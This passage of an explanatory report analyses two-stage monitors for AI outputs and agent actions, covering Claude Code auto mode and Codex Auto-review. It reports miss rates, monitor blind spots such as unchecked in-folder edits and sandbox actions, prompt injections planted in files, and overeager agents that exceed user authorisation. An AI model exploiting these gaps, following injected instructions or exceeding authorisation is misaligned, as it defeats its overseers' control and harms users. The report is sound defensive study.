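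The water-network screen cleared a case only when a fast model and a set of hand-written rules agreed on a benign cause, and sent the rest to the reviewer. Mu and colleagues found no loss in macro-F1 compared with sending everything to the reviewer. Macro-F1 averages separate scores for the four causes, so confusing two benign causes can lower it just as dismissing an attack can. The result therefore doesn't show how many attacks the screen dismissed.

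### One million outputs

Suppose an AI service produces one million outputs, of which 100 are harmful. The first stage sends 98% of the harmful outputs and 10% of the harmless ones to a reviewer. Of the outputs it receives, the reviewer catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

The first stage escalates 98 of the 100 harmful outputs and clears the other 2. It also escalates 99,990 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The reviewer therefore receives 100,088 outputs, about 10% of the total, and sorts them as the table shows.

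| Where the output ends up | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| First stage clears it | 2 | 899,910 |
| Reviewer clears it | about 5 | about 98,990 |
| Reviewer condemns it | about 93 | about 1,000 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

About 7 harmful outputs get through, 5 missed by the reviewer and 2 by the first stage. If the reviewer missed nothing, the number caught would rise from 93 to 98, compared with 95 if the first stage missed nothing, so the reviewer is the better place to start for an operator who wants to catch more. The reviewer's mistakes are also easier to find, because they are among the roughly 99,000 outputs it has already examined. The first stage's mistakes are among 900,000 outputs that no reviewer has read, and only a separate audit could uncover them.

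The first stage raises the share of harmful outputs from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000, but almost everything the reviewer sees is still harmless. As a result, the system blocks about 11 harmless outputs for each harmful one it stops, even though its overall false-positive rate is only 0.1%.

If every output went to the reviewer and its error rates stayed the same, it would catch 95 harmful outputs and wrongly condemn 9,999 harmless ones. With the first stage added, the reviewer catches about 2 fewer harmful outputs, wrongly condemns about 9,000 fewer harmless ones and does 900,000 fewer reviews.

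The number of wrongful condemnations the first stage prevents depends on which outputs were used to measure the reviewer's 1% false alarm rate. A company might measure it on ordinary traffic, although the reviewer will mostly receive outputs that look suspicious. In the worst case, all 9,999 of the reviewer's false alarms would be on outputs that the first stage also flags. The reviewer would then condemn 10% of the harmless outputs in its queue, and the first stage would have prevented no wrongful condemnations.

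A similar shift can occur with harmful outputs, usually in the operator's favour. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second detects a larger share of the true cases flagged by the first than of all true cases. If the first stage escalates 98 of 100 harmful outputs, a reviewer that would catch 95 of the 100 could catch up to 95 of those 98, or 97%. The operator therefore has to test the reviewer on escalated outputs to predict how the cascade will perform.

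A system that blocked an output whenever either monitor flagged it would catch 99.9 of the 100 harmful outputs if the two monitors' misses were unrelated. It would also block about 109,000 harmless ones, since the 10% flagged by the first monitor would be blocked without being checked by the second. The second monitor would still have to check the other 90%. Few products could refuse one harmless request in nine, so the designer would have to raise the first monitor's threshold and accept more misses from it.

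### Anthropic's 2025 comparison of first stages

In the example, the cascade catches slightly fewer harmful outputs than the reviewer alone. But when Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared different first stages for detecting jailbreaks, some of their cascades did slightly better than the strong classifier alone.

They trained the classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. Half tried to obtain information about building biological weapons and half were harmless. The harmful part of the test set had two sources:

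- About 4,000 prompts started from a fixed set of dangerous biology questions, disguised with jailbreak templates, foreign languages, ciphers and similar methods. Some of the disguises had not appeared in training.
- Another 2,500 came from people hired to attack an earlier Anthropic system, and had drawn a harmful answer from the model according to that system's output classifier.

The harmless part included many prompts that merely sound dangerous, so false alarms were more common than they would be in ordinary use.

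All the classifiers came from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. The second stage was always a fully trained classifier of the largest size. The researchers tried three kinds of classifier as the first stage: four smaller models that used between 0.6% and 25% as much compute as the largest, several activation probes, and copies of the largest model with only the last layer or layers retrained.

The probes differed mainly in how they combined thousands of token scores into one. Averaging over the whole prompt worked worse than even the smallest separate classifier, because a few dangerous sentences barely change the average of a long harmless text. The best low-compute probe kept a running average that gave the newest token half the weight, then used the highest value that average reached anywhere in the prompt.

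Anthropic measured performance with a version of AUROC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate. A larger area means that a classifier catches more at the same false-positive rate. Ordinary AUROC gives every percentage point of the false-positive rate equal weight, so the range from 50 to 60%, where nobody would run a safety filter, counts ten times as much as the range from 0 to 1%. Anthropic's version covers only rates from 0.1 to 10% and uses a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1 to 1% counts as much as the range from 1 to 10%.

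The researchers varied the share of prompts that went from each first stage to the second and plotted performance against cost. Two first stages, the copy with one retrained layer and the running-average probe, cut the cost more than tenfold with little loss in performance. The copy generally performed better, but the probe did better on budgets below 5% of the largest model's cost.

In part of this range, the cascade outperformed the strong classifier when the first stage's threshold was low enough, even without averaging the two scores. The first stage can only clear prompts before they reach the second, but some of the prompts it clears are harmless ones that the second would have wrongly flagged. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think the two models' errors are unrelated enough that a first stage with a low threshold clears many more of these than harmful prompts the second would have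 caught.

An operator can use the cascade's lower false alarm rate to catch more harmful outputs. In the example of a million outputs, the cascade wrongly condemns only 1,000, against 9,999 for the reviewer alone, so the operator can lower the reviewer's threshold. Suppose the reviewer then catches 99% of the harmful outputs it receives and wrongly condemns 10% of the harmless ones. The cascade now also wrongly condemns 9,999 outputs, but it catches 97 harmful ones, while the reviewer alone at its original threshold catches 95. The bounds on recall still hold, because at the new threshold the reviewer alone would also catch more, though with many more false alarms.

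The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later found that a probe and a separate classifier tend to make different mistakes. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because the finding comes from jailbreak attempts and the explanation depends mainly on how the models score harmless prompts.

The advantage also disappears if the first stage clears too much. The experiment treated every prompt that scored below the first threshold as harmless, even one just under it. With a high threshold, the cascade could do worse than its first stage alone.

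The hired attackers had worked against Claude 3.5 models and knew nothing of the probes, which read the activations of a Claude 3 model. The results therefore measure how many harmful prompts get through when attackers aren't targeting these classifiers.

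## Should the cheap stage also be allowed to condemn?

A first stage that clears an output for scoring 0.01 could also condemn one for scoring 0.99. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind tested a cascade that can do both. An activation probe looks for requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe clears prompts that score below a lower threshold and condemns those that score above an upper one, and a language model judges the rest. Without the upper threshold, this would be a clear-only cascade.

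### How the Gemini cascade performed

The researchers tested their monitors on nine sets of prompts, including long conversations, jailbreaks and prompts of nearly a million tokens. To compare monitors on a single scale, they took a weighted average of the error rates:

- False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50.
- Missed attacks have a weight of 5.
- False alarms on "hard negatives" have a weight of 2. These are harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

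A one-percentage-point increase in the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic counts as much as a ten-point increase in the miss rate on attacks. Google DeepMind wanted a monitor that almost never flags ordinary users but may sometimes flag security researchers.

On this scale, the probe alone had an error of 2.64%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a judge, had an error of 2.04%. Combining them gave a lower error than either alone and sent under 10% of queries to Flash. According to the paper, the combination cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every query.

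The error bars are wide, and most of the cascades overlap with each other and with the single monitors, so the cascade's lead over Flash could be chance. The saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy, but its size is unclear. The paper gives the share of queries sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If the probe costs almost nothing, a cascade that runs at a fiftieth of Flash's cost would send Flash about 2% of queries, unless the escalated prompts were shorter than average.

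The ranking also depends on the weight given to missed attacks. In an earlier version, that weight was 1, and the probe alone beat Flash by 0.88% to 1.32%. The researchers raised it to 5 because the thresholds chosen under the old weight let too many attacks through.

### When condemning costs less than escalating

Let *p* be the probability that an output with a given score is harmful. Let *L*_FP be the loss from condemning a harmless output and *L*_FN the loss from letting a harmful one take effect. The reviewer costs *c*₂ per output, misses a share *m*₂ of harmful outputs and wrongly condemns a share *f*₂ of harmless ones. The first stage has three options:

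| Decision | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Clear | *p* · *L*_FN |
| Condemn | (1 − *p*) · *L*_FP |
| Escalate | *c*₂ + *p* · *m*₂ · *L*_FN + (1 − *p*) · *f*₂ · *L*_FP |

Condemning costs less than escalating when

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*₂) · *L*_FP < *c*₂ + *p* · *m*₂ · *L*_FN

The left side is the loss from condemning harmless outputs that the reviewer would have released. The right side is the price of the review plus the loss from harmful outputs that the reviewer would have released.

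Suppose a review costs 2 cents and wrongly blocking a coding agent's command costs $5 of a programmer's time. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, the condition reduces to 1 − *p* < 0.02 / 5, so the first stage should condemn a command only when the probability that it is harmful is above 99.6%. If only 0.1% of commands are harmful, a score meets that threshold only if it is about 249,000 times as common among harmful commands as among harmless ones, which a test on a few thousand harmless commands can't establish.

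The closest published version of this rule is in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, an ICML 2026 paper on checking the reasoning of language models. It assumes that the expensive check is always right, so *m*₂ and *f*₂ are zero, and that the cheap check is calibrated, meaning that 90% of the answers it scores at 0.9 are correct. Under these assumptions, the best policy always has two thresholds, one for rejecting and one for accepting. How much this policy saves depends on how often the cheap check gives scores near 0 or 1. A check that gave every answer a score equal to the overall fraction of correct answers would be calibrated, but it couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

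Many cheap monitors don't produce a probability. The guardrail in *SafeHarness* (2026), a security system for agents, labels a proposed tool call (a request to run a command or use another program) "safe", "unsafe" or "uncertain". "Safe" lets the call proceed, "unsafe" blocks it immediately, and "uncertain" starts a deeper check. The program gives every "unsafe" call a fixed risk score of 0.85, which doesn't mean that 85% of those calls are harmful. An operator would have to measure the share that are harmful before applying the rule above.

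Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, credit Chow's work on optical character recognition in 1957 and 1970 with the idea of accepting a penalty to avoid a doubtful decision. Their cascade runs from a small model to a large one and then to a person, and it minimises a sum of errors, computing cost and referrals to the person. The sum counts all wrong answers equally, which suits exam questions. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which is about grading answers, also treats both verdicts alike, and any sufficiently confident verdict from its fast model, Jev, is final. In safety monitoring, one kind of error can be a thousand times worse than the other, so using the same confidence threshold for both verdicts is rarely the right choice.

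### How many reviews it saves

Suppose one output in a thousand is harmful and the first stage escalates 10% of all outputs. Out of a million outputs, the reviewer receives 100,000, of which at most 1,000 are harmful. Even if the first stage condemned every harmful output and no harmless one, it would eliminate at most 1% of the reviews. The rest are false alarms, which can only be reduced by improving the first stage or raising the suspicion score below which it clears outputs.

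Test sets often make condemning look far more useful than it would be on live traffic, because they contain so many harmful cases. By the paper's counts, more than a third of the prompts in the Gemini test were attacks. A clear-only cascade can catch an attack only by sending it to Flash, so it couldn't have caught most of them while sending under 10% of prompts there. On live traffic with few attacks, removing the upper threshold would add very few reviews.

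*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a clear-only cascade on 10,007 tool calls. A small classifier flagged 42.9% of them as critical and sent these to a language model, which also read the conversation. The published rates imply that about 3,200 calls were harmful and 6,800 legitimate, so a first stage that could condemn harmful calls without error would have avoided about three quarters of the reviews. But the real classifier flagged 16.35% of the legitimate calls, and it would have blocked all of those if it had been allowed to condemn. With the recommended language model as reviewer, the cascade blocked only 1.73% of the legitimate calls and still caught every harmful one. All the harmful calls contained the same command, however, so the test doesn't show how the cascade would handle a variety of attacks.

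Letting the first stage condemn outputs is more useful during a flood of harmful traffic. If an attacker adds 100,000 obvious attacks to the million ordinary outputs, the reviewer's queue doubles, and a first stage that condemns the attacks brings it back to its original length. This also spares the harmless outputs in the queue a longer wait. An operator could therefore switch on an upper threshold only when the queue passes a set length.

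### When the reviewer releases too much

The case for letting the first stage condemn can be much stronger when the reviewer makes mistakes. The reviewer in the earlier example of a million outputs misses 5% of harmful outputs and wrongly condemns 1% of harmless ones. If a harmful command costs $100 when it runs, the first stage should condemn an output when the probability that it is harmful reaches about 50%, rather than 99.6%. If a harmful command costs $1,000, the threshold falls to 9%, because the reviewer's 5% chance of missing it makes the expected loss from escalating it $50, ten times the cost of a wrongful block.

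This result is as much evidence that the reviewer's threshold is badly set as it is a reason to condemn early. Suppose the first stage puts the probability of harm at 60%, a harmful command costs $100, and the reviewer acquits. The acquittal lowers the probability to about 7%, so running the command has an expected loss of about $7, while blocking it has an expected loss of less than $5. The system should block the command whatever the reviewer decides, so the review wastes money. A review is worth paying for only if an acquittal would change the decision.

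When an output gets a high first-stage score, the first stage can condemn it, or the reviewer can require stronger evidence before acquitting it. Anthropic takes the second approach by using a weighted sum of probe and classifier scores. This takes more compute than condemning the output immediately, but a harmless output can still be cleared if the evidence in its favour is strong enough.

Reviewers sometimes release harmful outputs that a cheap monitor would have caught. Flash missed 8.7% of the prompts disguised with known jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind's probe missed only 2.4%. But the probe missed 42% of attacks rewritten as stories, compared with 21% for Flash. In Claude Code, the slower check also clears some harmful actions that the fast one flagged.

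When Pallakonda and colleagues used a smaller language model as the reviewer, it cleared roughly 1,070 legitimate calls and two harmful ones that the classifier had flagged. That is better than letting the classifier condemn, unless one harmful call does more harm than about 530 wrongful blocks. A call that steals a company's passwords might well do that much harm. But a somewhat larger reviewer cleared about 1,000 legitimate calls and none of the harmful ones, so replacing the reviewer was a better remedy than removing it.

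The miss rate in the rule must also come from outputs with similarly high first-stage scores. The reviewer may miss a much smaller share of these harmful outputs than of harmful outputs overall, in which case using the overall rate would make condemning look better than it is.

### What a weak first stage does with the power

*StepShield* shows how badly a two-sided cascade can perform. Its first stage uses 847 fixed text patterns associated with security problems to decide about three quarters of a coding agent's steps, and a language model decides the rest. The paper tests this cascade on 108 trajectories in which the agent went astray and 108 in which it did the task properly.

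| Monitor | Recall | Proper trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns alone | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Language model alone | 95.4% | 5.6% |
| Two-sided cascade | 75.9% | 44.4% |

The cascade saves 74% of the language model's cost, but it misses five times as many bad trajectories as the language model alone and flags eight times as many proper ones. The extra misses come from steps that the patterns wrongly cleared, so a clear-only cascade with the same lower threshold would miss at least as many. The extra false alarms come from steps that the patterns wrongly condemned. If the language model had reviewed those steps too, and judged each as it does when working alone, the cascade would have flagged at most 5.6% of the proper trajectories.

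False condemnations also accumulate over a long task, so a threshold that looks strict for a single action can be far too loose for an agent that takes many. The trajectories average about 13 steps. If errors were independent, condemning only 4.5% of harmless steps would interrupt 44% of proper trajectories.

Some of the cascade's apparent successes were accidental. The patterns matched harmless code that looked suspicious, so on average they raised the alarm five steps before the agent did anything wrong. *StepShield* still counts such an alarm towards recall. Only 40% of the cascade's detections came at the first harmful step or within the next three, compared with 89% for the language model alone.

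However, the patterns flagged fewer proper trajectories than the language model did (18.6% against 36.4%) on a larger test set based on the same incident templates as the patterns. The patterns worked tolerably on the kinds of work their designers anticipated and failed on new kinds. An operator who lets a cheap monitor condemn output should therefore test it on harmless work that its designers never saw.

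### Choosing what to escalate

Both thresholds so far are based on the assumption that doubtful scores should go to the reviewer. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* that a doubtful score is a poor guide to when the reviewer is needed, because the reviewer may do no better on that case. They train a second probe to predict how much more probability the reviewer would assign to the correct answer than the first probe does. A case goes to the reviewer only if the predicted gain is large enough. Otherwise the first probe's verdict stands, whether it clears or condemns.

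Two examples from their tests on detecting high-stakes conversations show the difference:

- A medical assistant received a wrist scan report. The first probe correctly rated the case low-stakes, but the reviewer was almost certain that it was high-stakes. Escalating by uncertainty would have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The second probe predicted this and kept the case back.
- A user asked a chatbot how to damage someone's car. The first probe confidently gave the wrong answer, so a rule based on uncertainty would not have escalated the case. The second probe sent it to the reviewer, who got it right.

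With a strong reviewer and a limit of 35% on escalations, this method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than escalating the most uncertain cases. With a reviewer that was worse than the probe on average, the advantage was 6.6 points. The method found the minority of cases in which the weak reviewer would help and stopped escalating at about 35% of cases, even when the limit was higher.

The second example matters most for a clear-only cascade, whose worst errors occur when the first stage confidently clears a bad output. A predictor of how much review would help could send for review some low-scoring outputs that a single threshold would clear. It could also identify suspicious outputs for which review would add nothing.

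Pona and colleagues' method can also guarantee a minimum accuracy at a chosen confidence level. In 500 trials with a target of 80% accuracy, the thresholds it chose fell short in 5.6% of trials, compared with 43.6% when they picked thresholds that looked good enough on the same data. However, the method found no acceptable setting in a third of the trials. Their data were evenly balanced between high-stakes and low-stakes cases. If only 0.1% of cases were high-stakes, a monitor that cleared everything would be 99.9% accurate, so an operator would need a guarantee about misses instead.

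*When to Trust the Cheap Check* offers separate guarantees for wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. The operator sets a limit for each, and the program adjusts both thresholds whenever the expensive check returns a result. The program also sends a small random share of the confidently accepted and rejected answers to the expensive check, because errors among them would otherwise go undetected. On Sudoku puzzles, this method used 46% fewer expensive checks than checking every move, and the share of puzzles solved fell only from 44.2% to 43.1%.

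The guarantee allows each error rate to exceed its limit by a margin that shrinks as cases accumulate. For rare harms, the margin shrinks too slowly for the guarantee to be useful. Suppose 100 of a million outputs are harmful, and 1% of confident verdicts are checked at random. At 90% confidence, the margin for wrongful clearances is over 100 percentage points, so the guarantee places no limit on them. The margin for wrongful condemnations is nearly 3 points, or about 27,000 harmless outputs. Actual errors may be far fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

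Rejecting a Sudoku move also has much milder consequences than condemning a person's work, because the model just proposes another move. If a monitor blocks a legitimate command, the programmer may have to find out why, and if it suspends an account, a customer may lose access to their own files.

### Speed and accountability

Letting the first stage condemn is much faster than asking a reviewer. In *AgentTrust* (May 2026), a paper on intercepting agents' tool calls, fixed rules block a dangerous action in about 2 milliseconds, whereas the language model takes about 1.6 seconds. If the action waits for the verdict, nobody is exposed to harm during those 1.6 seconds. Speed matters more when the output takes effect before the verdict, as when a chatbot's answer appears on the screen while the model is writing it.

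The rules can only condemn, and everything they don't block goes to the language model. Since the language model can add blocks but never remove one, adding it can only increase false alarms. They rose from 2.3% to 9.0% on the paper's own test set and from 2.1% to 4.8% on an independent one. Many of the new false alarms were for routine work, such as copying files to a test server, because the language model lacked information about the project's policies. The paper suggests using the language model only when the rules give an uncertain or mildly suspicious result.

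Using fixed rules to condemn an action is easier to defend when the rules express a prohibition rather than a guess. If a company forbids agents to delete its production database, a command to do so breaks the rule whatever the agent intended. The operator only has to check that the rule matches the right commands. A user wrongly accused because of a probe's score has much less to contest, since the score comes with no reason and no rule that the user broke. Even a language model may have too little information to justify an accusation. The fast check in *SafeHarness* receives the proposed call and at most 500 characters about the task, which can leave out the sentence in which the user authorised the action.

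Not letting the first stage condemn outputs also keeps the operator better informed, because the reviewer's verdicts show how often the first stage's flags are wrong. If the first stage condemns outputs by itself, the operator learns about false positives only from complaints or random checks.

### Pausing an action until review

A cascade can pause an action during review instead of condemning it or letting it run. A cascade that checks each command before it runs does this automatically. In a system that alerts people while the agent keeps working, such as OpenAI's internal monitoring, the operator can separately allow the first stage to pause actions without allowing it to condemn them.

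A pause needs much less certainty than a condemnation. Suppose a harmful command costs $100, would do all its damage before the review ended, and has a 95% chance of being caught by the reviewer. If holding up a harmless command costs $1, pausing is worthwhile when

*p* · 0.95 · $100 > (1 − *p*) · $1

which is true for any probability above about 1%. With the same reviewer and a $5 loss from a wrongful block, condemning required about 50%. A cheap monitor that is far too unreliable to condemn may therefore be good enough to pause.

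The advantage depends on someone completing the review. If the queue grows to several days, a pause does almost as much damage to harmless work as a refusal. Some actions, such as repairing a website that is down, also lose their value quickly. The operator has to decide in advance how long a pause may last and what happens if nobody has reviewed the action by then. If the action runs automatically, an attacker can succeed by keeping the reviewers busy.

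Several agent systems use milder responses than a final block:

- *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes guardrails that can return a tool call to the agent with corrections. If the agent still breaks the rule after a set number of attempts, the system blocks the call and sends a person the full history.
- A June paper that is also called *AgentTrust* (2026) reports that escalation to its language model never led to a hard block on a legitimate action. The worst result was a warning.
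- In *FinHarness* (2026), which monitors agents that handle financial tasks, an uncertain verdict doesn't stop the call. The agent receives the evidence and can drop the action, change its plan, ask a person or continue.

Warnings and feedback work well when the agent has made an honest mistake, because it can use them to correct itself. An agent that intends harm can ignore a warning and continue, so for that agent "uncertain" has the same effect as "safe". A pause holds the action in both cases, because the reviewer decides whether to resume it.

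## How do coding agents use two-stage checks?

A coding agent may read files, edit code and run commands hundreds of times in one session. Claude Code originally asked its user to approve most edits and commands. Users accepted 93% of these requests, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, has a model make these decisions instead. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive sessions now start in auto mode unless the user or their organisation chooses otherwise.

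### From proposal to verdict

Suppose a programmer types "clean up the PR". A PR, or pull request, is a set of code changes that someone proposes to add to a shared project. The agent reads the relevant files, tidies the code and then proposes a force-push, a command that overwrites the branch on the server and can erase a colleague's work. Claude Code puts each of these actions through the same sequence:

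1. It applies the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the action and an allow rule approves it.
2. It lets the agent read files, and edit files inside the project folder, without consulting a model. Anthropic's reasoning is that the programmer can inspect and undo such edits through version control. Edits to a few protected files, such as the project's Git records, still need a check.
3. It sends everything else, including the force-push, to the fast yes-or-no check. This filter is a language model that answers with a single token and has instructions to err towards blocking.
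4. After a "yes", the same model receives the same input with a different final instruction, which asks it to reason carefully. Its second answer decides.

The fast filter is only the last of several ways to clear an action. Users can also write allow rules, which are often too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule approving some kind of shell command. Many of these rules approved anything that starts with "python", which in practice means any program. Auto mode suspends such rules because they would let the commands that could do the most damage skip the filter.

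Unlike most of the cascades described so far, auto mode uses the same model for both stages. The first stage takes little compute because the model writes one token instead of a chain of reasoning. The second stage also saves compute, because its prompt differs from the first only in the last instruction, so the system can reuse nearly all of the processing it did for the first stage.

If the second stage blocks the force-push, the agent is told why and instructed to look for a safer route without working around the block. It might push to a new branch instead, or ask the programmer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the programmer has to approve actions by hand.

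### What the monitor is allowed to read

The filter and the second stage both receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose because the agent might persuade the monitor to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved a deletion. It also removes the results of tool calls, such as the contents of files and web pages, because an outsider can plant instructions in them.

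The monitor can often catch a harmful action without reading the file that prompted it. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address, and the agent follows it. The monitor never sees the file, but it can block the command because it sends passwords to an address the user never mentioned.

Anthropic tried giving the monitor other combinations of inputs. The monitor did worse on real cases of agents overstepping their instructions when it also read the agent's prose and the tool results. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

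Removing tool results hides information the monitor may need. If the agent wants to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the monitor can't tell whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up. It also can't determine what a script already in the project will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine command for deleting old build files and recompiling the program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so a monitor that reads only the command receives the same input whether the command will delete a folder of temporary files or the source code and its entire history.

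Researchers built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file, and gave each a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They ran auto mode in the official Claude Code program but used other companies' models as the agent and classifier, so the results are better evidence about the design than about the product Anthropic ships. The hidden harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% when nothing checked the agent.

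Wu and colleagues then replaced the classifier with a check that first runs each command in an isolated environment, then shows the same classifier model what changed. If the model flags the change, the system restores the earlier state. Harm fell to 6.9%, and the check blocked only 2.0% of the safe twins. In a separate test outside Claude Code, a model that read the full conversation but was not shown the commands' effects blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. It was more likely to block commands in general, but no better at distinguishing harmful ones from their safe twins.

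This weakness matters most in the stage that clears commands. Rehearsing only the commands that the fast filter flags would save time, but the filter would tend to clear commands with hidden harm because they look ordinary. Rehearsing every command added about half a second per approved command in these tests. Rehearsal also needs an environment cut off from the network, since restoring files does not bring back data that has already been sent out.

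Anthropic has since given the monitor a few facts from a source that the agent doesn't control. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself runs `git status` and shows the monitor whether there is any. It also checks whether a push would go to a public or private destination. The monitor now receives the project's standing instructions too, but still not ordinary tool results.

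### Most of the misses come from the second stage

Anthropic published error rates for the filter alone and for the two stages together. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Test set | Error measured | Filter alone | Both stages | Share of flagged actions that the second stage released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% | about 95% |
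| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% | about 11% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% | about 4% |

An action is overeager when the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a password it happened to find.

The first row shows why the filter isn't allowed to block calls on its own. It would have blocked about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary calls, whereas the two stages together blocked about 40. A session is allowed 20 blocks, and false alarms alone would use them up after about 235 checked calls at the filter's rate, compared with about 5,000 at the combined rate.

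The second stage also lets harmful actions through. The filter sent it 93.4% of the 52 overeager actions, and it cleared 11% of those, or 10.4% of the 52. This means the filter missed three or four actions and the second stage missed another five or six. Among the synthetic leaks, the filter missed 18 and the second stage missed 39.

Suppose 10 out of 10,000 calls are overeager. Of the calls that the filter flags, the second stage would then release about 810 harmless ones and one harmful one. This is worthwhile if the harmful call deletes a file that the programmer can restore, but perhaps not if it wipes a production database.

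Most of the misses come from the second stage, so it has the most room for improvement. A perfect second stage would cut the miss rate on overeager actions from 17% to 6.6%, while a perfect first stage with the current second stage might cut it only to about 11%. The 11% estimate assumes that the second stage would catch the same share of the extra cases it received as it does of current ones, but the extra cases may well be harder.

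Fifty-two cases are too few to estimate any of these rates precisely. The 95% confidence interval for nine misses out of 52 runs from about 9% to 30%, and the interval for the 11% figure runs from roughly 4% to 22%. In the much larger synthetic set, the second stage also misses more than the filter, but generated leaks may be easier to recognise than a real agent's overeager actions. The 52 actions also exclude any harmful action that everybody overlooked, because Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

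In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, it detected that a force-push would overwrite the branch, but treated the user's request to "clean up the PR" as consent. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering later actions too. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording that improved the results overall.

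A filter that answers in one token has little opportunity to find an innocent explanation. The second stage looks for innocent explanations and finds them for 95% of the false alarms. Unsurprisingly, it sometimes finds one for a real alarm too.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, a user can lift a block only by naming both the action and whatever makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" is not enough if the user doesn't name the branch that would be overwritten. An approval normally covers one action, and some blocks, including those on sending secrets outside the organisation, are meant to hold whatever the user says. The classifier now runs by default on Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6, so the published error rates may no longer apply.

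Anthropic considers the 17% a large improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all checks, and arguably a step back for people who read every request carefully. In a later Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers, auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did, so few people may read that carefully.

### A sandbox in place of the filter

OpenAI's Codex also uses two stages, but the first is a sandbox instead of a fast classifier. By default, the sandbox lets the agent read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, but not use the network. Under Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, a second agent decides on requests to exceed these limits, instead of the user. This reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to reason only briefly.

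Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the system with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review.
- The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720.
- It denied 7. In 4 of these cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in 3 it stopped and asked the user.

Under manual approval, the user would have faced 720 interruptions instead of 3. The escalation rate of 7.2% is close to the 8.5% of ordinary calls that Anthropic's filter flags, but this is probably a coincidence, because a programmer who constantly calls outside services will leave the sandbox far more often than one who works mainly on local files.

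Codex's sandbox works as a clear-only first stage, but it clears an action based on where the action takes place, without assessing whether it is harmful. The operating system limits what the action can reach, so a harmful command can destroy the project folder but can't upload it. By comparison, a command that Anthropic's filter wrongly clears may run with the user's full permissions. But the sandbox doesn't catch any harmful action that stays within its limits, even a blatant one.

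Trębacz and colleagues report recall for three kinds of test:

- On synthetic cases of overeagerness, the reviewer denied 90.3%. These covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations.
- On synthetic prompt injections, in which planted text tries to redirect the agent, it denied 99.3% of attempts to run remote code, steal secrets or upload files. When they added destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%. They say that most of these extra misses were too minor to deserve a block.
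- On the hard part of a test called MonitoringBench, it denied at least one action in 96.1% of the harmful trajectories.

OpenAI's 90.3% is hard to compare with auto mode's 83% on overeager actions, because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones. OpenAI's figures also measure only the reviewer, which doesn't see actions inside the sandbox. If a fifth of harmful actions took place there, a reviewer that stopped 90.3% of the rest would stop about 72% of all harmful actions. The figures are from the spring, and according to Anthropic, OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review in the summer.

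OpenAI and Anthropic give their reviewers different material to read. OpenAI shows its reviewer the agent's visible updates and the relevant tool outputs, and withholds only the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up, though it rarely does. OpenAI's reviewer can therefore check that "job abc123" appeared in the user's list of jobs, while Anthropic's cannot. But it also reads text that an attacker may have written and explanations from the agent whose request it is judging. The published recall figures don't show which design is better, because the companies also used different test sets.

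### Actions that no model reviews

OpenAI warns that Auto-review does not protect against a model that is hiding its intentions. Such a model could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions. A model could also do damage there by mistake. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harms in their tests would not have reached its reviewer.

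Claude Code has the same gap wherever it clears edits based on their location. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave it 128 requests to delete branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests ranged from precise to vague, and the forbidden targets closely resembled the permitted ones. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe.

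Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, a miss rate of 81.0%. Of those 115, 51 were edits to files in the project folder, which no classifier checked. The classifier checked the other 91 unsafe actions and let through 64 (70.3%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it checked.
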